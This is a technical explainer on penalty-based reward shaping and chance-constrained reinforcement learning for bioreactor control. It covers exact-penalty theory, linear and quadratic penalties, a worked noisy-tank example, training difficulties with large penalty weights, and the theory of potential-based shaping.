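# Penalty-based reward shaping with tuned weights for probabilistic safety constraints in learned-model control

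## Background: training a controller on a learned model under safety limits

Penalty-based reward shaping is a way to make a controller trained by reinforcement learning respect safety limits. Reinforcement learning algorithms improve a decision rule by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, so if overfilling a tank gives a higher reward than stopping at the brim, the trained controller overfills it. The designer therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks a limit, and must choose how large the penalty is and how far inside the true limit it starts. Chemical engineers have developed a version for batch reactors in which an outer search chooses that starting point so that the limits hold with a stated probability.

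### The reactor as a decision process

A fed-batch bioreactor is a vessel in which cells grow, with nutrients added during the run and the product collected at the end. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues simulated one in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), using a cyanobacterium that makes phycocyanin, a pigment for food and cosmetics. The run is divided into twelve intervals. At the start of each interval, the controller sets the light intensity and the nitrate inflow, then holds both constant until the next.

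The state $x_t$ consists of the concentrations of biomass, nitrate and product in the vessel at interval $t$. The action $u_t$ is the pair of settings. A policy $\pi$ maps the state to an action. It is usually a neural network, and during training it returns a probability distribution over actions so that training keeps exploring different actions. Each action is followed by a reward $R_{t+1}$. In this reactor, the reward is a small deduction for abrupt changes in the settings. At the end of the batch, it also includes the final concentration of product.

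Starting concentrations and growth parameters vary, so the vessel's next state follows a probability distribution $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$. This notation assumes that the current state and action contain everything from the past that is relevant to the next state. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards that fit this assumption make up a Markov decision process. The assumption is slightly too strong here, because a growth parameter may differ between batches but stay constant within one, and earlier measurements then contain information about it that the current state lacks. The network in this study also receives the two previous states and actions, which recovers some of that information.

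Over a batch of $T$ intervals the rewards add up to the discounted return, and the quality of a policy is the average return over all the batches it might produce:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R_{t+1}, \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal of the field as maximising an expected sum of rewards. The reactor has two limits, a ceiling on nitrate and a ceiling on the ratio of product to biomass, and neither appears in $J$.

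### Why the policy trains on a learned model, and what goes wrong

Training a policy by trial and error takes many batches. The phycocyanin study allows up to 200 policy updates with 1,000 simulated batches each, or 200,000 batches per training run, and the early batches use nearly random control settings. In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) say they train offline because real data are expensive and learning on a live process is dangerous. Their reactor grows microalgae for the pigment lutein over six intervals. Offline training fits a model of the dynamics to process data, then trains the policy on that model. Mowbray and colleagues fitted their model to 32 batches, while the second of the two phycocyanin experiments used eight. Both teams used Gaussian processes, regression models that return a variance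 along with each prediction. Both also used a set of differential equations to simulate the plant, the system on which the policy finally runs.

A policy that learns from samples can be trained by running the learned model, without differentiating it. *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025), which trains a policy on a surrogate model of enzyme expression in cells, points out that conventional model-based control needs the model's derivatives, which are often impractical to compute when the dynamics are stiff, random or piecewise.

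Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return tends to favour one whose return is overestimated, even when each prediction is unbiased. Suppose a hundred candidate policies would all truly earn 100, and the model's estimate of each has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The highest estimate will be about 112 on average. Better data shrink this bias in the example, but an accurate model does not prevent it in general. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a regression problem in which the prediction error goes to zero as data accumulate, while the over-optimism of the resulting decisions stays above a fixed positive bound.

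Control poses a further problem, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as distribution shift. The learned model is reliable near its training data, but policy training uses its predictions at the states the new policy visits. As the policy improves according to the model, it moves into regions with little data. If the model's errors there make outcomes look better than they are, the policy stays in those regions.

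*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this a precise form. Two models of the dynamics are exploitable if some pair of policies changes rank between them, so that $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ under one model and loses under the other. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair exists in any policy set that contains an open region, unless the two models rank every policy alike or one of them rates all policies equally. Restricting attention to nearly optimal policies does not help. The size of the reversal does depend on the horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with $\delta$ the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any next-step event, no reversal exceeds $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as

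$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this excludes reversals larger than 1, where the maximum return is 10. The theorem does not cover a reactor with continuous concentrations. It proves that a bad pair exists, but not that training will find it.

Training finds such policies in practice. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned simulator of a battle-arena video game and tested it in the real game. Runs climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games and then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates, and no quantity inside the simulator tracked the fall. The original model correctly predicted the rate of tower destruction, an important event, on its own training data, but on the final policy's games it predicted 1.79 times the true number.

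Some studies find much less of this. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), the policy for a simulated robot earned closely matching returns in the model and in the true environment, provided the simulated stretches were short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small gaps on a swing-up task, probably for the same reason. Batches of six or twelve intervals are also short, but each must be simulated to its end, when the reward for product arrives, and eight or 32 batches are not much data. Safety limits add to the problem because the most profitable operating point often lies right at a limit, where a small optimistic error in the model is enough to push the plant over it.

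### Three meanings of "safe"

Consider a machine that fills a tank once. The controller chooses a fill target $u$, and the level comes out at

$$x = u + w,$$

where $w$ is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The reward is $u$, so a higher target is always worth more. The level must stay at or below 10 with probability 95%. There is only one decision, and the policy shrinks to a single number.

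Under the weakest reading, the limit must hold only on average, $\mathbb{E}[x] \le 10$. The average level equals the target $u$, so $u = 10$ is allowed, and the optimiser chooses it because reward rises with $u$. Since normal noise is symmetric, half of all fills then exceed the limit.

This is the reasoning behind the rough estimate by Petsagkourakis and colleagues that a constraint satisfied in expectation fails about half the time. The estimate assumes symmetric noise and an optimum at the limit. A tank that reached 10.1 in 99 fills out of 100 and 0.1 in the other would also average 10. In their own simulations, policies trained with a penalty that started at the true limits, with no margin, kept both limits throughout the batch in 51% of 1,000 runs in one experiment and in 24% in the other. A batch fails if it breaches either limit at any point, so the share that succeeds can fall well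 below half.

Much of the literature instead bounds the expected accumulated cost, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c(x_t,u_t)\big] \le d$, which has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small problem in which one action earns a unit of reward and does a unit of damage, and the other stops both. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy takes the harmful action five times and then stops. If only the average damage must not exceed five, the best policy takes the harmful action with probability 5/6 each time. A sixth of its episodes then do no damage, and about a third do more than five units.

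The middle reading is a chance constraint, $\mathbb{P}(x \le 10) \ge 1-\alpha$, with $\alpha = 0.05$ for the tank. The target now has to be some distance below 10, called the safety margin.

On the strictest reading, the limit must hold whatever the noise. No target for the tank can guarantee this, however low, because a normally distributed variable has no upper bound. Hard limits do make sense for actions. The phycocyanin controller's output passes through a function that keeps light and inflow within their permitted ranges, so those limits always hold.

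*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks the readings of a safety limit as three levels of safety. It places penalty terms at the lowest level, with average constraints, because they only encourage the system to respect a limit. That description fits a penalty used alone, which does not guarantee any probability of staying within the limit. Any claim to the middle level, probabilistic safety, has to rest on the margin and a separate check.

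A limit on expected total cost can enforce a chance constraint if the cost is 1 in every interval with a violation and 0 otherwise. The probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, so keeping that number below $\alpha$ also satisfies the chance constraint, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows. However, the limit on expected cost is stricter than the chance constraint. A policy that breaks a safety limit in 4% of batches, and stays over it for five intervals each time, meets a 95% requirement, but its expected number of violations is 0.2, four times the 0.05 allowed under the stricter limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint without being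 equivalent to it.

### The joint chance-constrained problem

For the reactor, write each limit as a function that must not be positive. The nitrate ceiling becomes $g_1 = c_N/800 - 1 \le 0$, where $c_N$ is the nitrate concentration. With $n_g$ such limits, the full problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R_{t+1}\Big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0 \sim p(x_0),\quad x_{t+1}\sim p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t),\\
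& u_t \sim \pi(u_t\mid x_t),\quad u_t \in \mathbb{U},\\
& \mathbb{P}\Big(\bigcap_{t=0}^{T}\{g_j(x_t)\le 0 \text{ for } j=1,\dots,n_g\}\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines of conditions describe how batches unfold and keep the actions inside their permitted set $\mathbb{U}$. The last line is the safety requirement, which is joint, meaning that a batch counts as safe only if every limit holds at every time.

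Requiring all the limits to hold together with a given probability is far stricter than requiring each to hold with that probability separately. Two limits over twelve intervals make 24 conditions. If each held with probability 95%, independently of the others, all of them would hold in only 29% of batches. Real violations tend to cluster, since a vessel with too much nitrate in one interval will probably have too much in the next, and clustering raises that figure. The size of the increase depends on the policy, and there is generally no formula for it. Petsagkourakis and colleagues call the problem generally intractable, and they estimate the probability by simulating many batches and counting those that stay within every limit.

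The safety requirement applies to the plant, but during training only the learned model can be sampled. A policy can therefore satisfy the probabilistic constraint by a comfortable margin under the model's transition probabilities and still violate it under the plant's true ones.

The two process-control studies follow much the same steps. They first fit the model to batch data, except in the first phycocyanin experiment, which uses known equations with uncertain parameters. They then tighten each limit by a safety margin and train the policy in simulation, subtracting a penalty from the reward for any violation of the tightened limits. The penalty is a fixed weight $\kappa$ multiplied by an amount that grows with the violation. Afterwards they run the trained policy through many simulated batches and count how often all the true limits hold throughout the batch. If this share is too low,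 the margins need to be wider. A share far above $1-\alpha$ suggests that the policy is sacrificing product for more safety than required. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate, proposes new multipliers for the margins, and the policy trains again. This outer loop took at most 13 rounds in the phycocyanin experiments.

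## Linear and quadratic penalties, and what makes a penalty exact

Whether a finite weight $\kappa$ can enforce a limit exactly depends on how the designer measures the violation. Write $[g_j]_+ = \max(0, g_j)$ for the amount by which a policy breaks limit $j$, and $[g]_+$ for the list of these amounts over all the limits. The penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) - \kappa\,\big\|[g(\pi)]_+\big\|,$$

where the double bars stand for some way of turning the list into one number. Three choices are common:

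$$\|[g]_+\|_1=\sum_j [g_j]_+,\qquad \|[g]_+\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j [g_j]_+^2},\qquad \|[g]_+\|_2^2=\sum_j [g_j]_+^2 .$$

The 1-norm, the 2-norm and the squared 2-norm are three ways to combine constraint violations into a single penalty. For violations of 0.3 and 0.4, they give 0.7, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. If both violations shrink to a tenth, so do the 1-norm and the 2-norm, but the squared 2-norm shrinks to a hundredth. With a single limit, the 1-norm and the 2-norm both equal the overshoot, which gives a linear penalty, and the squared 2-norm equals the overshoot squared, which gives a quadratic penalty.

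The notation of the two process-control studies makes this difference easy to miss. Petsagkourakis and colleagues raise a $p$-norm to the power $p$, so their $p = 2$ case is a quadratic penalty. Mowbray and colleagues leave out the power, so $p = 2$ gives the unsquared 2-norm. The same $\kappa$ can therefore produce very different penalties. If nitrate exceeds its ceiling of 800 by 8, then $g_1 = 0.01$, and a weight of 100 subtracts 1 from the reward under a linear penalty but only 0.01 under a quadratic one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020), another bioreactor control paper from the same group, gives the quadratic version in full as a weight times the sum of squared violations over every limit and every interval.

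### Lagrange multipliers and the exactness threshold

Suppose first that the tank from the background section fills without noise, so the level equals the target $u$. The reward is $u$ and the best safe target is 10. Raising the limit by a small amount would raise the best reward by the same amount, so the limit's Lagrange multiplier is 1. In general, the multiplier $\lambda_j$ is the rate at which the best attainable reward grows as the designer relaxes limit $j$. It is zero for a limit that does not restrict the best policy.

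With a linear penalty, the controller maximises $u - \kappa\max(0, u-10)$. Above 10, each extra unit of target adds 1 to the reward and $\kappa$ to the penalty. The best target is therefore exactly 10 if $\kappa$ is greater than 1, but if $\kappa$ is less than 1, the objective grows without limit and there is no best target. A penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, it gives the same optimum as the constrained problem. For this tank, the threshold weight is 1, which is the constraint's multiplier.

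The same holds with many limits. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that respects them all, and assume that $\pi^*$ also maximises the Lagrangian, $J(\pi) - \sum_j \lambda_j g_j(\pi)$. If $\kappa$ is at least as large as every multiplier, then for any policy $\pi$

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)-\kappa\sum_j[g_j(\pi)]_+ &\le J(\pi)-\sum_j\lambda_j[g_j(\pi)]_+\\
&\le J(\pi)-\sum_j\lambda_j\, g_j(\pi)\\
&\le J(\pi^*)-\sum_j\lambda_j\, g_j(\pi^*) \;=\; J(\pi^*).
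\end{aligned}
$$

The first line replaces $\kappa$ with the multipliers, none of which exceeds it. The second holds because $[g_j]_+$ is never less than $g_j$, and the third is the assumption about the Lagrangian. The final equality holds because each $g_j$ either is zero under $\pi^*$ or has a zero multiplier. No policy can therefore have a higher penalised objective than $\pi^*$. If $\kappa$ is strictly greater than the largest multiplier, the first inequality is strict for every policy that breaks a limit, so every such policy has a lower penalised objective than $\pi^*$.

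For the unsquared 2-norm, the threshold is the 2-norm of the multipliers, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\sum_j \lambda_j [g_j]_+ \le \|\lambda\|_2\,\|[g]_+\|_2$. With multipliers of 3 and 4, the weight must be above 4 for the 1-norm and above 5 for the 2-norm. The 2-norm requires a larger weight because it is smaller than the 1-norm when a policy breaks several limits at once.

Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces exact penalties to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. These papers extended the big-M method from linear programming, which puts a large penalty M on breaking a constraint. Nocedal and Wright (2006) give the standard textbook statement in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of their *Numerical Optimization*. Their theorem has a weaker conclusion because it does not assume that the solution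 optimises the Lagrangian everywhere. When the penalty weight is above the threshold, the constrained solution is a local optimum of the penalised problem, so it beats nearby alternatives but perhaps not distant ones.

A finite threshold does not always exist. Burke shows that one exists at a solution exactly when the problem is "calm" there, which means that loosening the limits slightly improves the best nearby reward by at most a fixed multiple of the loosening. Rewriting a limit in an equivalent form can destroy calmness. For example, the tank's limit $u \le 10$ is equivalent to $\max(0,u-10)^2 \le 0$. Loosening the right-hand side to 0.0001 allows a target of 10.01, a gain of a hundred times the loosening, and this ratio grows without bound as the loosening shrinks. No linear penalty with a finite weight is therefore exact for the rewritten limit, and neither is a quadratic penalty on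 the original limit, because the two penalties are identical.

### Why a squared penalty leaves a small violation

With the quadratic penalty, the noise-free controller maximises $u - \kappa(u-10)^2$ above the limit. Setting the derivative $1 - 2\kappa(u-10)$ to zero gives

$$u = 10 + \frac{1}{2\kappa}.$$

A weight of 10 gives a target of 10.05, and a weight of 100 gives 10.005. The violation shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero, because the penalty is almost flat just above the limit, where a tiny overshoot adds much more reward than penalty.

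In a general problem with policy parameters $\theta$, the gradients at the constrained optimum satisfy $\nabla_\theta J = \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla_\theta g_j$. At the optimum of the quadratic penalty, they satisfy $\nabla_\theta J = \sum_j 2\kappa [g_j]_+ \nabla_\theta g_j$. Matching the two shows that, for large $\kappa$, each limit that restricts the policy is exceeded by about $\lambda_j/(2\kappa)$, so the violation is largest where loosening the limit would increase $J$ the most.

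Nocedal and Wright credit the quadratic penalty to Courant, who proposed it in 1943. One of their examples minimises $x_1 + x_2$ over a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$ around the origin, where the solution is $(-1,-1)$. With a weight of one half on the squared violation, the optimum moves to about $(-1.1,-1.1)$, outside the circle, while a linear penalty returns $(-1,-1)$ for any weight above 0.5. They also show that any penalty that depends smoothly on the violation alone, not just the quadratic, has zero slope at the limit, so it cannot cancel the reward's slope there. An exact penalty of this kind therefore needs a kink. Smooth exact penalties exist, but their formulas include estimates of the multipliers and are considerably more complicated.

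For a controller with safety margins, this leftover violation is a minor problem. If the penalty starts at $10 - 1/(2\kappa)$ instead of 10, the noise-free tank fills to exactly 10. Random variation is much harder to allow for.

### The tank with noise

Now restore the noise, so the level is $x = u + w$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the requirement is that at most 5% of fills exceed 10. During training, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward of each simulated fill, and the algorithm maximises the average:

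$$u - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,u+w-10)\big].$$

Raising the target slightly adds to the overshoot only in the fills that overflow. The expected overshoot therefore grows at a rate equal to the probability of overflow, and the best target satisfies

$$1 = \kappa\,\mathbb{P}(x>10), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{P}(x>10) = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

A weight of 20 gives an overflow probability of exactly 5%, with a target of about 9.18. This probability does not depend on the amount of noise, but it does depend on the reward. If the product triples in value, so that the reward becomes $3u$, and the limit, noise and penalty stay the same, the condition becomes $3 = 20\,\mathbb{P}(x>10)$ and 15% of fills overflow.

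For the quadratic penalty, the condition is $1 = 2\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,x-10)]$. This fixes the average overshoot at $1/(2\kappa)$, the same as the violation that was left over without noise. The probability of overflow then depends on the noise. For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,x-10)\big] = \sigma\big[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big], \qquad z = \frac{10-u}{\sigma},$$

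where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An overflow probability of 5% means $z = 1.645$ and an average overshoot of 0.0104, which requires a weight of about 48. If better equipment then halves the noise, the same weight allows about 9% of fills to overflow. Each overflow is now smaller, so the controller can afford more of them for the same average overshoot.

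| Change to the tank | Linear penalty, κ = 20 | Quadratic penalty, κ ≈ 48 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Reward triples | 15% | 13% |
| Noise halves | 5% | 9% |
| Noise doubles | 5% | 2.7% |

A weight on expected overshoot is an amount of reward per unit of overshoot, not a probability, and the probability it produces depends on the rest of the problem. Even the simple rule $1/\kappa$ holds only when the reward has slope 1 and the target moves the level one for one. It also covers only one limit at a time, not a joint requirement. In a reactor, the designer knows neither the slope of the reward nor the distribution of the violations in advance, because both depend on the policy.

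Noise also helps explain a common complaint about penalties. In their paper on dynamic optimisation, Petsagkourakis and colleagues warn that too small a weight makes the policy ignore the limits, while too large a weight makes it over-conservative. Without noise, over-conservatism should not occur at the optimum, since the best target never falls below 10 at any weight. With noise, a linear weight of 1,000 lowers the best target to about 8.45. One fill in a thousand then overflows, which is a fiftieth of the rate the requirement allows, but the lower target loses product.

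### Exactness theorems for trained policies

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought exact penalties to a widely used family of training algorithms. At each update, their method (P3O) maximises an estimate of the improvement in reward minus

$$\kappa\sum_i \max\big(0,\ \text{expected cost}_i - d_i\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the allowed level of cost $i$. The theorem states that the penalised update and the constrained update have the same set of solutions whenever $\kappa$ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. The proof follows the chain of inequalities given earlier.

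The weight must be strictly greater than the largest multiplier. If the two are equal, the solution sets can differ. In the noise-free tank with $\kappa = 1$, for example, every target from 10 upwards gives the same penalised reward. The proof also assumes that the constrained solution optimises the Lagrangian over all policies. Convex problems usually have this property, but problems with neural-network policies need not.

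In the noisy tank, a penalty weight $\kappa$ above the multiplier may still be too small to make the safe target globally optimal. Suppose the designer penalises the excess probability of overflow, $\max(0, \mathbb{P}(x>10) - 0.05)$, with weight $\kappa$. The best safe target is 9.18, where the multiplier is about 4.85. But the penalty can never exceed $0.95\kappa$, since a probability cannot exceed 1. If the controller can choose targets up to 20, it can choose 20, where overflow is certain, and receive $20 - 0.95\kappa$. This beats the safe target until $\kappa$ exceeds about 11.4, so between 4.85 and 11.4 the safe target is only a local optimum. A capped penalty on failure has a related problem over long horizons.

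P3O also applies the maximum to the average cost over many rollouts, whereas the process-control penalties apply it within each rollout and then average. If the limit in the tank is on the average level, P3O's exact solution is $u = 10$, and half of all fills overflow. A penalty within each rollout discourages individual overflows, but normally distributed noise makes some overflow unavoidable, so no finite weight brings the probability to zero. A penalty is exact only for a particular constrained problem, and neither version's problem includes the 5% requirement unless the designer builds that probability into the cost.

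P3O worked well for limits on average cost. On a task that rewards a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but confines it to a narrower zone, P3O earned an average reward of 254 at a cost of 46, under a limit of 50. Constrained Policy Optimization, an established alternative, earned 214 and exceeded the limit with a cost of 58. On a second task, P3O's average cost was 0.51 against a limit of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that one fixed weight gave good results across tasks if they first rescaled the estimated advantages to a standard spread. An advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Tripling every reward leaves the rescaled estimates unchanged, so this solves the problem of the tripled reward in the tank example. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a similar linear penalty with a fixed weight of 5 on simulated driving.

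Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, proved that policy-gradient training with a quadratic penalty can reach a nearly optimal and nearly safe policy. To encourage exploration, they maximise the entropy, or evenness, of the policy's visits to different states and actions, rather than a task reward. The theorem applies to the last policy that training produces, which is the one an engineer would deploy. Earlier guarantees for this problem covered only averages over the whole training run, in which safe policies can offset unsafe ones.

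The proof works because the problem is convex in the frequencies with which the policy visits each state and action, even though it is not convex in the policy's parameters. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a softmax policy (one that turns a score for each action into a probability), and a smooth, locally invertible relation between the policy's parameters and its visit frequencies. It also assumes strong duality to show that a policy that does well on the penalised objective is nearly safe. Strong duality means that, with a suitable Lagrange multiplier, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value.

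The weight has to grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ to bring both the loss of entropy and the expected violation below $\varepsilon$, which is consistent with the quadratic penalty's inexactness and its leftover violation of $\lambda_j/(2\kappa)$. The number of rollouts in the guarantee grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 64. Wolf and colleagues expect the true requirement to be lower. Expected return is a simpler function of the visit frequencies than entropy, so much of the argument should carry over to ordinary rewards. However, the theorem doesn't cover a reactor with continuous concentrations, and its constraint is again an average.

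### What a steep penalty does to training

A larger weight makes the optimum safer, but it can also make the optimum harder to find, because training has only a limited number of noisy rollouts. The designer therefore can't simply choose an enormous weight and rely on the margins for the rest.

For the noisy tank with a linear penalty, one can estimate the gradient by differentiating each fill's penalised reward with respect to the target. A fill that stays under the limit contributes $+1$, and one that overflows contributes $1-\kappa$. At the best target, where the overflow probability is $1/\kappa$, these contributions average to zero with a variance of $\kappa - 1$. Raising the weight $\kappa$ from 20 to 1,000 therefore requires about fifty times as many fills for the same precision. At a weight of 1,000, a batch of 20 fills has a 98% chance of containing no overflow, in which case the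 estimate is $+1$ and points towards a higher target. A single overflow changes the estimate to $-49$. Even a batch of 1,000, the size in the phycocyanin study, would contain no overflow 37% of the time.

That calculation differentiates the simulator, which makes the methods in use look better than they are. The Reinforce algorithm, which Petsagkourakis and colleagues use in their paper on dynamic optimisation, instead multiplies a rollout's whole penalised return by a random factor that measures how changing the policy's parameters would alter the probability of the actions taken. A large penalty therefore also amplifies the noise in that factor.

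Even without noise, a steep penalty limits the step size. Gradient ascent on the quadratic penalty becomes unstable just above the limit when the step size exceeds $1/\kappa$. With a weight of 48, climbing from a target of 5 to the limit therefore takes at least 240 steps. Nocedal and Wright call the general problem ill-conditioning. The objective curves very sharply in some directions and gently in others, so no single step size suits both. A linear penalty has no such curvature, but its slope jumps at the limit. With a weight of 1,000 and a step size of 0.01, a target just above 10 falls to about zero in a single step, then needs roughly a thousand steps to climb back. If training stopped at a random step, the policy would usually be far too cautious, even though the penalty is exact.

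P3O also introduces error by evaluating a new policy on the states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error that is proportional to $\kappa m \sqrt{\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of limits and $\delta$ is the average divergence between the two policies. If the weight $\kappa$ doubles, $\delta$ has to fall to a quarter to keep the bound the same, so each update has to be smaller. In one experiment by Wolf and colleagues, on a small grid world, training took about 5,000 epochs at a weight of 1 and 10,000 at a weight of 100. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further mostly made training slower.

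Many algorithms also fit a value function, a network that predicts the return from each state, to reduce noise in the gradient. Fitting usually minimises squared error, which rare large penalties can dominate. With a quadratic weight of 1,000, a fill that overshoots by 0.5 incurs a penalty of 250. If the network fails to predict that penalty, the one fill adds 62,500 to the total squared error, as much as 62,500 ordinary fills with an error of 1 each. The network then uses its capacity to fit the penalties and predicts ordinary rewards less accurately. It also tends to smooth out the sudden drop at the limit, which makes safe states near the limit look worse than they are. P3O fits separate networks to the reward and to each cost, so the weight $\kappa$ does not enter the fitting.

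Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, still list the need for careful tuning as a main weakness of penalty methods, which often need large weights and, when poorly tuned, produce either persistent violations or excessive caution. Their method divides the squared violation by the squared length of the constraint's gradient, which makes the correction weaker where the constraint is steeper. The penalty also no longer depends on the units of the limit, so measuring nitrate on a different scale would leave it essentially unchanged. They add a multiplier that adapts during training, because the squared term alone would still leave a violation.

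## The reward-shaping theorem and why a safety penalty falls outside it

Reward shaping began as a way to speed up training. When the reward comes only at the end of a task, an algorithm has little to learn from along the way, so the designer adds smaller rewards for apparent progress. The trained policy may then collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of extra reward that leaves the best policies unchanged in every task. A safety penalty does not have this form, because its purpose is to make a different policy the best one.

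### A bicycle that went in circles

The standard example of shaping gone wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a reward for progress towards the goal and no penalty for movement in the opposite direction. The agent learned to drive in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the stretch towards the goal and received no penalty on the stretch back.

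*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the theorem, illustrates the problem with a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 whenever the agent steps backwards fixes this.

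### Potential-based shaping and its proof

Potential-based shaping applies this cure to any task. The designer gives every state $x$ a number $\Phi(x)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $x$ to $x'$ the term

$$F(x,u,x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x).$$

(This $\Phi$ has nothing to do with the normal distribution function in the tank calculations.) Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

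$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(x_T)-\Phi(x_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last terms remain. In an endless task with $\gamma<1$ and bounded potentials, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(x_T)$, shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way the total is $-\Phi(x_0)$, which depends on the starting state but not on the policy.

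Since this holds for every trajectory, it also holds on average, however random the dynamics are. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal and the ranking of the others doesn't change. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

For example, take three states A, B and G, where G ends the task, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent starts at A. It can go straight to G for a reward of 8, or go to B for no reward and then to G for a reward of 10. The detour is better, with a discounted return of 9. Let the potentials be 2 at A, 5 at B and 0 at G. Shaping adds $0.9\times5-2=2.5$ to the reward for the step from A to B and subtracts 5 from the reward for the step from B to G, so the detour's discounted shaping total is $2.5-0.9\times5=-2$.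 Shaping also subtracts 2 from the reward for the direct step.

| Route | Return without shaping | Return with Φ(G) = 0 | Return with Φ(G) = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → G | 9 | 7 | 23.2 |
| A → G | 8 | 6 | 24 |

The last column shows what happens if the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero. The direct route now has the highest return because it reaches G one step earlier, so the potential of G is discounted less.

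The error can be much larger when an episode can end in several ways. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped reward favours the first goal for any $\gamma$ above 10/99. Grześ also shows that the potential must be zero wherever a trajectory stops, even if the designer cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. A reactor batch ends this way, so its final potential must be zero whatever the concentrations are, although the same concentrations can have any potential halfway through the batch.

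### The converse, and how much it rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping term $F(x,u,x')$ is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with $F$ is optimal without it.

The simplest case is a bonus that depends on the action. Suppose two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, and $F$ adds 4 for one and 1 for the other. A potential depends only on the states, so it cannot produce this difference. If the original reward is 1.5 higher for the action with the smaller bonus, that action is better without shaping but worse by 1.5 with it.

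In the converse, the designer picks $F$ first, and an adversary then picks the dynamics and the reward. The result is that no shaping other than potential-based shaping is harmless for all dynamics. This does not imply that $F$ spoils every task, or the particular task at hand. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people sometimes mistakenly take the converse to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based.

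### Testing the safety penalty

With $\gamma=1$, potential-based terms sum to zero around any closed loop, since the agent ends at the potential where it began. Suppose nitrate in the reactor rises from 780 to 820 and then returns to 780. A linear penalty with weight 100 on the ceiling of 800 subtracts 2.5 when nitrate reaches 820 and adds nothing when it returns to 780. The penalty sums to $-2.5$ around the loop, so it is not potential-based.

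If the excursion to 820 yields extra product worth 2, the best policy without the penalty makes the excursion. With the penalty, the excursion has a net loss of 0.5, so the best policy stays at 780. The penalty is meant to change the best policy in this way, but the theorem's conditions exist to prevent such changes.

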